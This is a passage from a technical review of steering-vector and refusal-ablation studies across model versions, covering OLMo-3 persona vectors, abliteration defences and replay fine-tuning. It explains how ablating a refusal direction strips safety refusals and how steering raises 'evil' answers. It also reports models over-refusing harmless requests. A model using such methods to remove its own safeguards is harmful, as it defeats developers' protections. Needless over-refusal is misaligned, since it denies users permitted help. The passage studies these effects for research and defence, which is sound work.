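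They conclude that pretraining establishes the direction and post-training only strengthens or weakens its effect. The results support that, but they do not quite show a steady response. The significance tests compared each effect with zero, not with the effect on an earlier version, and a test between versions would have flagged the drop at DPO as a change. The random and shuffled controls also covered only pretraining checkpoints, so they do not show how much an arbitrary vector would have affected the chat model.

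A replication on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data, mostly succeeded. Its earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, already yielded working vectors. Early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly kept their effect in the chat version, but vectors for evil from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect there. This failure somewhat helps the argument, because a test that every vector passed would provide no evidence of persistence.

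However, the successes on Apertus required larger coefficients on the chat model than on the pretraining checkpoints. The coefficient rose from 0.2 to 0.5 for sycophancy and from 0.15 to 0.7 for impoliteness. A version test holds the coefficient fixed, so it might well have shown a much weaker response.

### Directions that are present before the behaviour

If training reuses directions, some of them should exist before the behaviour they later control. Arditi and colleagues checked for this in an appendix to their refusal study. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through four chat models and the base models they were trained from, then compared the activations with each chat model's refusal direction. In both the base and chat models, activations lined up with that direction on harmful instructions and much less on harmless ones. Base models do not refuse harmful requests, so safety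 training appears to have attached refusal to a distinction already present in the base model.

This is weaker evidence than a steering result, because nobody added the direction to a base model or ablated it from one. It also seems to conflict with the finding by Du and colleagues that the refusal direction carries over only partly from base to post-trained models. Both can be true if a base model separates harmful from harmless text along many directions and the chat model's direction is one of them.

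The base-model result complicates the persistence argument. The direction was present both before and after safety training, but the model went from never refusing to refusing nearly every harmful request, so the processing after the direction must have changed. Finding an old direction in a new model therefore shows that a representation has persisted, but only an intervention can show whether later layers still use it in the same way.

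Zeng and colleagues intervened by steering gpt-oss-20b with the "evil" vector from its fine-tuned variant. The variant's answers averaged 55.59 out of 100 for evil under the evil instruction and 3.79 under the opposite instruction. Adding the vector to the original model produced an average evil score of up to 61.61.

That last score averaged 61.61, with a standard deviation of 44.42. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is √(61.61 × 38.39), or 48.6, which would require every answer to score either 0 or 100, so most answers must have been close to one extreme or the other. In some of the failures, the refusal began in the chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before its answer), where the model moved towards harmful content and then returned to the safety policy.

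The result fits the reuse claim, since the original model responded to a direction that the usual recipe would not reveal in it. Fine-tuning may have removed an obstacle to evil answers without creating the mechanism that produces them. But the evidence is weaker than for OLMo-3. Zeng and colleagues used no random or shuffled control vectors, the 61.61 figure is the best result from many combinations of layer and strength, and gpt-oss-20b was also the judge.

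### Reasoning vectors moved between related models

Traits such as evil are partly a matter of tone, so a sceptic might expect them to carry over unusually easily. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) studied mathematical reasoning instead. They trained one vector for each layer by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rather than computing it from a difference in means, and kept the model's own weights frozen. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9%, close to the 43.8% achieved by training the whole model.

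The researchers then moved each set of vectors into related models of the same size and depth. They expressed the result as a normalised gain:

gain = (accuracy with borrowed vectors − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with own vectors − accuracy with none)

A gain of 1 means the borrowed vectors worked as well as the model's own, and a negative gain means they did harm.

| Vectors from | Model steered | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
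|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Base | Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Instruct | Base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Instruct | Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Math | Base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Math | Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

The top two rows, which use vectors from the base model, are closest to a version test because the Instruct and Math models are later models in the same family. The Instruct models kept between 0.55 and 0.94 of the gain, while the Math models, which training had changed more, kept only about a third. We would expect this pattern if the response is stronger when two models share more machinery.

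Some of these ratios are fragile. Qwen2.5-7B Instruct scored 35.82% with no vectors and 38.89% with its own, so both of its ratios divide by a gap of about three points, and the −0.34 reflects a loss of only one point. The Llama result also depends on the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds the user's question. With the template that gave 0.74, accuracy rose from 3.33% to 17.03%. With a different template, the base model's vectors changed accuracy from 11.81% to 11.66%. The weights were identical in both cases, so a tester who changed the template along with the model version could have wrongly reported that the mechanism was lost.

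Another finding by Sinii and colleagues limits what the transfer of their vectors can show. A vector they trained for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To", and appending "To" to the prompt produced about three quarters of the same improvement. If such a vector kept its effect after an update, that would show that the model still turns that direction into the word "To" and that starting this way still helps. It would be little evidence that the direction itself has any part in reasoning. Adding a vector tests only the layers after the insertion point, so a vector added near the end tests very little of the model.

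### Context grounding, where several measurements agree

Gupta and Gupta brought together more kinds of evidence than the other studies. They studied context grounding, a model's tendency to follow a passage in the prompt over its memory. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with nine recipes. Five versions of reinforcement learning produced small gains, and fine-tuning on conflicting passages produced a moderate one. Among answers that followed either the passage or memory, DPO raised the share that followed the passage from 0.586 to 0.964 on the kind of question used in its training.

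The grounding direction came from the starting model, before any of this training. Adding it to that model raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 0.467 to 0.584, while random vectors of the same length had no such effect. The DPO-trained model reached 0.759 on the same questions, so steering recovered

(0.584 − 0.467) / (0.759 − 0.467) = 0.40

or the 40% of the gain mentioned earlier, without changing a single weight. This suggests that much of what DPO achieved was already within the starting model's reach. It leaves 60% that a push along this direction did not reproduce.

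Subtracting the same frozen direction from the trained models also had a large effect. The DPO model's share fell to 0.425, compared with 0.701 with a random vector, and the model fine-tuned on conflicting passages fell to 0.267, compared with 0.672. Both results are below the starting model's 0.467, although the sets of questions differed slightly, so the subtraction seems to have removed more than training added. This shows that the trained models still depend on the direction, but not that their gains came specifically from it. The figures also can't be used to measure how the response differed between versions, because the researchers added the vector to the starting model and subtracted it from the trained ones.

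The most persuasive support came from a separate measurement. In each trained model they audited, Gupta and Gupta disabled the attention heads one at a time to find the eight that mattered most for grounding. Seven or eight of these were also among the starting model's top eight. A similar search using a fact-recall task found none of the same heads, so the overlap was not simply due to a few heads that matter for every task.

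They also tracked the direction while training a model with DPO. In the first fifth of training, the rate of following the passage rose from 0.577 to 0.932. Yet the re-extracted direction hardly changed, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.968 with the original throughout.

Gupta and Gupta concede that a stable direction and a stable set of heads cannot rule out new computation elsewhere. They had reason to be cautious because they had found a second direction that also influenced grounding and had a cosine of only 0.146 with the first. In three of four tests, the second direction kept its effect when they removed the first from the activations.

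### Vectors that work at a cosine of 0.3

The OLMo-3 study contains the best evidence for persistence and also the most awkward fact for it. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector for the same trait at the end of pretraining, which is an angle of about 73 degrees. If f is the final vector scaled to length 1, an early vector e of the same length can be written as

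e = 0.3f + 0.95u

where u is a direction at right angles to f. With a coefficient of 0.5, the push along f is 0.15 of the average activation length, and the push along u is about 0.48. Most of the push goes in a direction that the final vector does not contain at all, yet the trait still appears.

The small push along f may produce the whole effect, or the later layers may also respond to some of u. A tester could distinguish these explanations by comparing the effect of steering with the final vector at 0.15 to that of the early vector at 0.5. If the effects match, the shared part is enough to produce the response. If the early vector has a much larger effect, the model responds to several directions for the same trait. Under either explanation, the direction that the recipe finds can move a long way before a frozen vector stops working.

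The traits themselves also changed over that period. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a language model label the kinds of evil in the answers used to build each vector, and sadism, or harm for pleasure, became more common as pretraining went on. The sycophantic answers less often avoided directly challenging a problematic view. A score from 0 to 100 for "evil" or "sycophantic" does not distinguish between kinds of evil or sycophancy, so the response to steering could stay level while the answers changed in these ways.

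Defenders of the persistence reading can question whether a cosine of 0.3 means much internal change. The same study extracted evil vectors from the final pretrained model in three ways, using character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. The cosines between them were all below 0.5, yet the vectors raised the evil score by similar amounts, 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points on average. All three came from the same weights, so two effective vectors can point in quite different directions even when the model has not changed. Early checkpoints also tended to produce fewer usable answers. Averaging over fewer answers adds noise, which lowers the cosine even if the underlying direction stays the same.

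Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the cosine rose steadily over pretraining and the answers also changed in kind. But the first comparison does weaken the objection. It also weakens the defenders' argument, because if several distant directions have the same effect, a frozen vector's success is less of a coincidence than they supposed. The figure of 0.016 for random directions is the wrong benchmark if a model has a whole region of directions that produce evil answers. For reasoning, at least, there is evidence that different directions don't work equally well. When Sinii and colleagues trained further vectors at right angles to the first in two middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each new one performed worse than the last.

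After a short round of preference training, a steady response is stronger evidence that the mechanism has persisted than it would be after months of further pretraining. Almost all of pretraining separates the earliest OLMo-3 vectors from the final ones, which is far more training than a typical update to a chat model involves. The DPO run that Gupta and Gupta tracked is closer to a typical update, and the cosine stayed above 0.96 in that run.

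A steady response is stronger evidence that a mechanism has persisted if it would rarely occur after the mechanism had changed. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of updates that keep a mechanism leave the response steady. If only 10% of updates that replace the mechanism also leave the response steady, then a steady response multiplies the odds of persistence by 9.5. If 60% do, it multiplies them by only about 1.6. None of these studies measured how often the response stays steady after a mechanism is replaced. Measuring that would require models in which researchers had deliberately replaced a mechanism while keeping the behaviour the same.

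### Continuity of function

The defenders' best reply is that the internals may have changed but that this doesn't matter. On this view, a mechanism is whatever performs a certain function. If adding the same steering vector still makes the model more sycophantic by the same amount, the part that turns the vector into sycophancy still performs its function, even if its weights and the direction it responds to most strongly have shifted. Moskvoretskii and colleagues similarly treat the early vectors as a less refined form of the same persona.

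A steady response is enough for some purposes. A developer who suppresses sycophancy by subtracting a vector needs to know whether the subtraction still works after an update. A frozen-vector test measures this, and if the vector still had its effect, a cosine similarity of 0.3 would be no reason to reject it. The test is also useful to a researcher who studies a base model and wants to know whether a way of controlling it will carry over to the chat model.

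The reply is less convincing when the question is whether the model's behavior still has the same causes. Adding a vector bypasses the earlier layers, which normally determine when the direction becomes active. If an update made a model start flattering users who mention their job title, without changing how later layers respond to the sycophancy vector, steering would give the same response as before. To rule that out, a tester needs evidence about the parts that activate the direction, such as the results of Gupta and Gupta's separate search for attention heads.

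## The case that a changed response reveals what ordinary behaviour hides

It is easier to show that a model's internals have changed than to show that they haven't. Suppose two versions of a model both refuse every harmful request in a safety test, so their refusal counts can't distinguish them. A tester then ablates the refusal direction in each, and one version answers 80% of the requests while the other answers only 10%. If that gap is well above the noise floor, the two versions can't be refusing in the same way, because the same computation under the same intervention would have given the same result.

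The argument works best with a re-extracted vector, because rotating the residual stream does not by itself weaken that vector's effect. If the response still differs, the versions differ in how much refusal depends on the direction the extraction recipe finds.

### Longer refusals that survive ablation

The numbers in that example are close to real ones. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) wanted to protect chat models against ablation. They suspected that refusal is easy to remove because models refuse in a short, formulaic way, which concentrates the signal in one direction. So they had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each response gave a neutral overview of the topic, then refused, then explained the ethical reason. They fine-tuned three chat models on a mix of these refusals and 5,711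 ordinary instructions and answers.

For every model, fine-tuned or not, they computed new candidate directions and kept the one whose removal reduced refusal the most without making too much of the text incoherent. They then asked 550 harmful questions and had another language model judge the answers.

| Model | Version | Refusal without ablation | Refusal with ablation | Response (points) | Coherent answers with ablation |
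|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 100.0% | 20.7% | −79.3 | 100.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Extended refusal | 100.0% | 92.7% | −7.3 | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 93.1% | 15.1% | −78.0 | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Extended refusal | 100.0% | 90.9% | −9.1 | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Original | 93.8% | 13.6% | −80.2 | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Extended refusal | 100.0% | 96.7% | −3.3 | 96.2% |

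The two Llama versions have identical refusal rates, but their responses to steering differ by 72 points, with a standard error of about 2.

The original models stayed fully coherent under ablation, but none of the fine-tuned ones did. Ablation lowered the extended-refusal Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 46.4 to 41.8, compared with a drop from 47.5 to 46.8 for the original. In the smaller Qwen model, perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, went from 26.7 to 49.5. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal has become entangled with the model's other abilities.

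The loss of coherence may have inflated the refusal rate, because the judge sorted answers into safe and unsafe, and a garbled answer to a harmful question counts as safe. But even if every incoherent Llama answer was wrongly counted as a refusal, the true rate would still be about 82%, four times the original model's 20.7%. A second judge put the three fine-tuned models' refusal rates at 89% to 95%.

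Their explanation is less secure than the result itself. They measured the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and found that ablation shrank it less in the fine-tuned models. In Llama, it fell from 112.0 to 83.3 in the original model and from 74.6 to 61.0 in the extended-refusal version. After ablation, the two averages were closer together in the model that kept refusing than in the one that stopped, so distance alone can't explain the continued refusals.

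This change is also visible in ordinary behaviour. An extended-refusal model asked about phishing first writes a paragraph on how email spoofing works and only then refuses. Anyone who read a few answers would notice this, though someone who measured only the refusal rate would miss it.

### Differences between models with matching refusal rates

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found a difference between training checkpoints that ordinary answers would be less likely to reveal. The paper studied OLMo-2-1B, a small open model with published checkpoints from each stage of its post-training. The checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning each refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts. However, ablating a re-extracted direction removed markedly fewer refusals from the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint than from the later ones.

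Simple measurements of the activations would have missed this too. The refusal directions of all these checkpoints were closely aligned and similar in length, and only the intervention distinguished them. It is unclear why they responded differently, because the checkpoints also differ in their data, their objectives and how long they trained.

In a second experiment, Labunets trained versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings for the refusals. Labunets compared the versions at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Ablation removed fewer refusals as the number of openings increased.

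The proposed explanation uses a quantity called stable rank. Take the activation on each refused prompt, subtract the average harmless activation, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M. Its stable rank is

sr(M) = (sum of all squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

No single direction can account for more than 1/sr(M) of the total squared length of the rows of M, where sr(M) is the stable rank. Ablating one direction can therefore remove all of that length when the stable rank is 1, but leaves at least half of it when the stable rank is 2. Labunets proved that a similar matrix built from the first words of the training refusals has a stable rank of 1 divided by the share of the most common opening. This equals 1 if every refusal starts with "I", and 8 if eight openings are equally common. Training on varied openings also raised the stable rank of the activations.

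Labunets cautions that stable rank does not measure how strongly a direction drives behaviour. The earlier comparison supports this, because its checkpoints had similar stable ranks but different responses. The study also covers only one small model, and it tested each direction on the same prompts that produced it.

Ordinary refusal rates can even rank models in the wrong order for robustness. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) compared versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model pretrained with different safety measures. The version trained on filtered text, plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones, refused harmful prompts most often before ablation but lost many of those refusals afterwards. The refusal rate barely changed in a version that was also trained on example refusals and harmfulness tags.

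This evidence is suggestive at best, with only 50 harmful prompts per model, and the team's method for finding directions weakens it further. As they describe it, they subtracted each group's average before looking for the main axis of variation. That removes the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, which is what the difference-in-means method uses. If a model kept refusing after the team ablated a direction, the model may have been robust, or the direction may have had little to do with refusal. The same doubt applies to their finding that Qwen3 lost no refusals.

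### Sequential fine-tuning and replay

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado come closest to running a version test on refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks can weaken a model's refusals, and a common remedy is replay, which mixes a few safety examples into each round of training. They asked which part of replay preserves the refusals.

They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models with LoRA on three tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. The replay conditions added the same 500 examples every time, made up of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers. The training loss was

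L = task loss + β × (loss on the supplied replay answers) + α × (squared distance from the original model's next-token scores)

Setting each coefficient to 0 or 1 gives four conditions:

- **Task only** (β = 0, α = 0) ignores safety.
- **Supervised replay** (β = 1, α = 0) trains the model to give the supplied refusals and helpful answers.
- **Distillation** (β = 0, α = 1) trains it to keep behaving like the original model on the replay examples.
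- **Combined replay** (β = 1, α = 1) does both.

The table gives averages over three task orders, measured after the last task. "Refusals removed" is the relative drop defined earlier, measured on 60 harmful prompts after ablating each model's own re-extracted direction. Harmful compliance is measured on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound unsafe.

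| Model | Condition | Cosine with original direction | Refusal without ablation | Refusals removed | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Original | 1.000 | 0.97 | 69% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Llama | Task only | 0.891 | 0.64 | 65% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Llama | Supervised replay | 0.827 | 1.00 | 6% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama | Distillation | 0.995 | 0.98 | 71% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
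| Llama | Combined replay | 0.992 | 0.95 | 54% | 1.4% | 10.5% |
| Mistral | Original | 1.000 | 0.72 | 42% | 52.1% | 4.8% |
| Mistral | Task only | 0.737 | 0.15 | −29% | 69.6% | 2.8% |
| Mistral | Supervised replay | 0.718 | 0.99 | 19% | 1.0% | 28.0% |
| Mistral | Distillation | 0.976 | 0.70 | 32% | 46.7% | 7.9% |
| Mistral | Combined replay | 0.960 | 0.94 | 30% | 7.1% | 17.3% |

The original Llama model refused about 58 of the 60 prompts, and ablation cut that to about 18. After supervised replay, the model refused all 60, and ablation left about 56. The change was already present after the first task, when ablation removed only 3% of refusals. When the researchers repeated one task order with three random seeds, ablation removed 6%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The re-extracted direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts, but refusal no longer depended on it much.

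Ordinary tests would have caught only part of this change. A test of harmful requests would have shown a slight improvement. Tests of the new skills would have shown no meaningful difference, because Llama's final code scores were between 52.8 and 53.9 in all four conditions. But on the over-refusal test, refusals of harmless requests rose from 12 out of 250 to about 62. A developer who ran that test would have known that something had changed, but not that refusal now survived ablation. Over-refusal and resistance to ablation are also partly separable, since combined replay doubled over-refusal but ablation still removed about half the refusals.

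The Mistral results support the argument less. The original model refused only 72% of the prompts and complied with half of the HarmBench requests, so supervised replay made a large and obvious change to its ordinary behaviour. Its response to ablation changed less. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by about 30 percentage points in the original model and about 19 after supervised replay. With 60 prompts, that difference is only about one standard error if we treat the arms as independent.

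The −29% for Mistral after task-only training is the −0.29 mentioned earlier. The model's low baseline refusal rate exaggerates this figure, which amounts to two or three more refusals with ablation than without. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one task order with three seeds, they got an average of −0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.36, so even the sign is uncertain.

A smaller check on Gemma-2-9B used one task order. Ablation removed 15% of refusals after supervised replay and 59% after distillation, which matches the contrast in Llama. It removed 64% after combined replay, more than after distillation alone, whereas in Llama it removed less after combined replay than after distillation. The response after supervised replay is therefore weak in all three models, though its size varies a lot, and the rest of the ordering does not hold across models.

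Tracking how far the direction has moved (the cosine column) without running the intervention can be misleading. In Mistral, task-only training and supervised replay moved the direction by almost the same amount, but one model then complied with 69.6% of harmful requests and the other with 1.0%.

Ablation was only partly effective even in the original models, which weakens every result in the table. It left Llama refusing about 30% of the prompts and Mistral about 42%. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a much stronger effect on unmodified models, with refusal falling from between 0.92 and 0.99 to between 0.02 and 0.06, and no change from ablating a random direction. So Ruellan and Benavides-Prado may not have had the most effective direction at the start, and they may have missed it by more after replay. They concede that another direction or layer could account for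 the surviving refusals. One candidate is a direction built from several kinds of refusal, which Joad and colleagues found suppressed refusals across all their categories when ablated. If ablating it also removed the refusals that survive supervised replay, the Llama result would suggest a gap in the panel more than a new mechanism.

### Steerability across the stages of OLMo-3

There is less evidence from traits other than refusal. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) steered models towards or away from honesty and tested them on yes-or-no moral dilemmas. For each model, Clark trained a separate small adapter that rotates and rescales parts of the weight matrices, rather than adding a vector to the residual stream. The score, out of 100, rewards answers that flip in the intended direction and penalises flips in the wrong direction or on unrelated questions.

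OLMo-3-7B suits this comparison because its post-training splits into two branches. The Instruct branch trains the model for chat and safety, and the Think branch trains it to write out its reasoning. The table gives the steering score after each stage and, in brackets, the share of honesty-related answers that flipped.

| Branch | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
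|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 1.8 (5.3%) | 0.6 (3.3%) | 0.3 (2.5%) |
| Think | 4.2 (9.6%) | 1.2 (3.6%) | 6.4 (14.5%) |

Clark hypothesises that safety training adds filters near the output that block persona changes, while reasoning training keeps the internals more flexible. The drop at DPO in both branches fits what Moskvoretskii and colleagues found with persona vectors in the same model family. But the effects are tiny. The same method scored 31.2 on Gemma-3-1B, and Clark reports that scores typically vary by 5 to 7 points between random seeds. The entire fall in the Instruct branch is 1.5 points, and even the rise at the end of the Think branch is only about as large as the seed variation.

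The Instruct branch is also a poor example of a hidden change, because plain prompting showed the loss of steerability more clearly than the adapter did. When Clark prompted the models to be honest or dishonest, the prompts scored 10.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.0 after each later stage. In the Think branch, prompting scored 0.0 throughout, so if the later rise is real, only the internal intervention detected it.

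### What a frozen vector would have done

All of these studies fitted their intervention to each version separately. *RefusalGuard* (2026) calls this a comparative analysis, whereas an anchored analysis holds the original model's geometry fixed. The replay study doesn't show whether the original Llama's refusal direction would still have removed refusals after supervised replay. It might have worked as badly as the re-extracted one, or considerably better.

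Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that attacks along the refusal direction transfer well to fine-tuned models, which would make a steady response to a frozen vector common. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of vector on the same models and got different results from each.

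Abbas and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with two variants trained to behave well despite small disturbances. During training, the researchers disturbed the input embeddings in one variant and the residual stream at the fourth of 32 layers in the other. The table shows how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused after ablation.

| Model | Own vector | Original model's vector | Vector from the activation-trained variant |
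|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-trained variant | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Activation-trained variant | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The activation-trained variant looks harder to strip of refusals than the original when tested with the frozen vector. When tested with its own vector, it looks slightly easier, but that difference is within the noise. The 95% intervals for the two vectors on this variant do not overlap.

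The embedding-trained variant's re-extracted vector was a poor one. A tester who used only that vector would conclude that the variant's refusals had become much harder to remove (38.1% against 20.4%), but a vector borrowed from the other variant brought the figure down to 13.7%. A weak response to a re-extracted vector can therefore mean that refusal has become robust, or that the recipe found a bad direction or a decoy that someone had trained into the model. Either could explain the result for supervised replay on Llama. Its 6% is far more extreme than anything in this table, but nobody has tried a borrowed vector on it.

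### A changed response is not necessarily a bad one

If the Llama result is what it seems, the model refuses more harmful requests than before, and its refusals are harder to remove. That is an improvement for a developer who publishes the weights and worries about people editing them. But the model is also about five times as likely as before to refuse an innocent question that sounds dangerous. Both effects accompany the same drop in the steering response, and the size of that drop isn't enough to determine which effect matters more.

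Some developers set out to produce this change. Xie and colleagues train the model to refuse while ablating the refusal direction at random places in the network. They report that this cuts the success rate of six kinds of attack by about 95% across four model families. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and trains the model to refuse while all the refusal directions found so far are disabled, so that it has to form new ones. A steering-response test ought to flag either model after such an update, and the developer ought to welcome the flag because the change was intended.

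The opposite error, missing a real change, is more dangerous. After task-only training, ablation removed 65% of Llama's refusals, compared with 69% in the original model. A tester looking at this relative drop would see little change, even though harmful compliance had risen from 5.8% to 38.3%. The absolute response would have shown the change, because it shrank from about −0.67 to about −0.42, but any ordinary test of harmful requests would have shown it too.

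## The case that the response cannot say what changed

Both readings so far assume that a steering vector corresponds to something definite in the model, so that a steady or changed response is evidence about that thing. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many different vectors would produce the same outputs, so steering can't reveal which of them, if any, the model uses. If they are right, a changed response shows that something changed but not what, and a steady response is little evidence about the rest of the model.

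### Vectors with the same effect

Before choosing a next token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. If a tester adds αv to the activation at one layer, and α is small, then

logits ≈ o₀ + αJv

Here o₀ denotes the logits without steering, and J is the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is how much logit i rises when the j-th number in the activation rises by one unit.

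Now take a vector v₀ that has no effect on the logits, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and steering with v + v₀ gives the same logits as steering with v. So does steering with v + 2v₀ or v − 50v₀. If a toy model's output depends only on the first two of three numbers, the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) steer it identically.

The algebra is sound, but it matters only if real models have such directions, which together make up the null space of J. The shape of J doesn't guarantee that they do. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per activation and a vocabulary of far more than 4,096 tokens, so every direction could in principle affect some logit. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore rely on the effective rank, the number of directions whose influence is more than a tiny fraction of the strongest one's. They put it at 57 for Llama and at 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B. But they estimated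 these figures from how activations varied over 200 prompts, not from J. Activations from 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 dimensions, so the estimate would have been small for any J.

Direct measurements give them partial support. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2-2B a small number of directions carry most of the influence on the final layer, and the rest have little. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computed 768 Jacobians for each of four models and fitted power laws to the strengths of their directions. A power law never reaches zero, which suggests that most directions have a weak effect rather than none. The claim then becomes that a great many vectors have nearly the same effect. That is still a problem for the other two readings, but the claim fails when the push is long enough, because a direction with a hundredth of the usual influence has a full-sized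 effect when the push is a hundred times as long.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also argue that testing more prompts would not help, because a direction invisible on one prompt is invisible on the others. They assume that all prompts depend on the same directions. A direction that matters only for questions about tax would appear inert in any test that did not include such questions.

### Could the experiment have found a difference?

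The paper's experiment is weaker than its proof. Venkatesh and Kurapath built vectors for formality, politeness and humour in two chat models, using 50 pairs of contrasting prompts per trait. They then added random perpendicular directions to each vector and generated ten answers to each of 100 new prompts with the original vector and with the altered one. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 using a rule based mainly on word lists.

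The altered vectors seemed to work just as well. With ten random directions per trait, the average Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores) was 0.080 in Qwen and 0.100 in Llama. Both values were below the limit of 0.2 that Venkatesh and Kurapath had set for calling two vectors equivalent.

However, steering with the random direction alone achieved between 95.6% and 101.5% of the original vector's efficacy. This looks more like a warning sign than the further support the paper takes it to be, because a direction in the null space should have no effect on its own. Either adding almost any vector makes these models more formal, polite and funny, or neither vector had much effect and the scores match because both are close to the unsteered score.

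The second explanation seems more likely. In another test, of formality in Qwen at four steering strengths, including zero, the scores for the original and altered vectors differed by less than 0.022. The paper describes this as a deviation below 2.5%. If that percentage is relative to the score, the scores were about 0.88 or higher even without steering. Suppose the unsteered score is 0.90, the formality vector raises it to 0.92 and the random direction leaves it at 0.90. The random direction then gets 98% of the vector's score without having any effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute some of their odder figures to scores at the top of the scale.

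The size of the alteration is also a problem. They describe choosing it to keep the altered vector about as long as the original, but adding anything at a right angle makes a vector longer. For the length to stay within 1% of the original, the addition can be at most 14% as long as the original vector. Unless they rescaled the result, they were comparing each vector with a near copy of itself.

They also compared logits, which avoids the ceiling in the scores. They divided the shift caused by adding a random direction to v by the shift caused by replacing v with another random vector, and got ratios between 0.49 and 0.90. They treat any ratio below 1 as evidence of equivalence. But if J scaled every direction equally, and so had no null space, the expected ratio for vectors of equal length would be 1/√2, or 0.71, because the distance between two such vectors at right angles is √2 times their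 length. All three Qwen ratios are above 0.71 and all three Llama ratios are below it. In Qwen, the added direction moved the logits about as far as the steering vector did, which is evidence against the claim that this direction has no effect on the output.

A final test repeated the comparison on different kinds of prompt, such as emails and medical topics. Across 24 combinations of model, trait and prompt type, Cohen's d ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, always above the original limit of 0.2.

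So the experiments can't distinguish two equally strong effects from two weak ones. Venkatesh and Kurapath offer an explanation that would hold despite these objections: a random push changes many logits slightly but in no consistent direction, so it barely changes a trait score. The insensitivity would then lie more in the score than in the model, though the result is much the same for someone comparing versions.

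### Similar behaviour from different edits

There is better evidence that different vectors can have similar effects. The early OLMo-3 persona vectors that still worked at a cosine of 0.3 are one example. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven shifted the model's behavior the intended way on average and none was clearly best, although the vectors often pointed in different directions.

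The most useful case is one where the researchers knew the right internal edit. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of that state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They located a small set of directions that encoded the bit and flipped it there without changing the written text. In two variants of the task, the model then applied the next move to the edited value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for equally complex edits elsewhere. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had altered the state, not just the answer.

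They then steered the same model in the first variant with a function vector, made by averaging the outputs of a few influential attention heads. It produced the intended next state in 64.3% of held-out examples. The median cosine between the two interventions was 0.254, although the model's behaviour alone might suggest that they were doing the same thing. Only 5.7% to 13.4% of the function vector's squared length lay in the directions that held the bit.

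Shih and colleagues caution that later layers could still convert one edit into the other. If those layers don't, an update might move or rebuild where the model stores the bit without changing its response to the function vector.

### What a panel can see

Venkatesh and Kurapath consider only one version of a model. What follows extends their formula to two versions and is a derivation, not one of their results. Let J be the old version's table of sensitivities and J′ the new one's. The same push shifts the old logits by about αJv and the new ones by about αJ′v, so the difference is

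αJ′v − αJv = α(J′ − J)v

A panel of 12 vectors can test the update's effect on at most 12 of 4,096 dimensions, or 0.3%. Any change confined to the other 4,084 leaves every response unchanged. A hundred vectors would cover only 2.4%.

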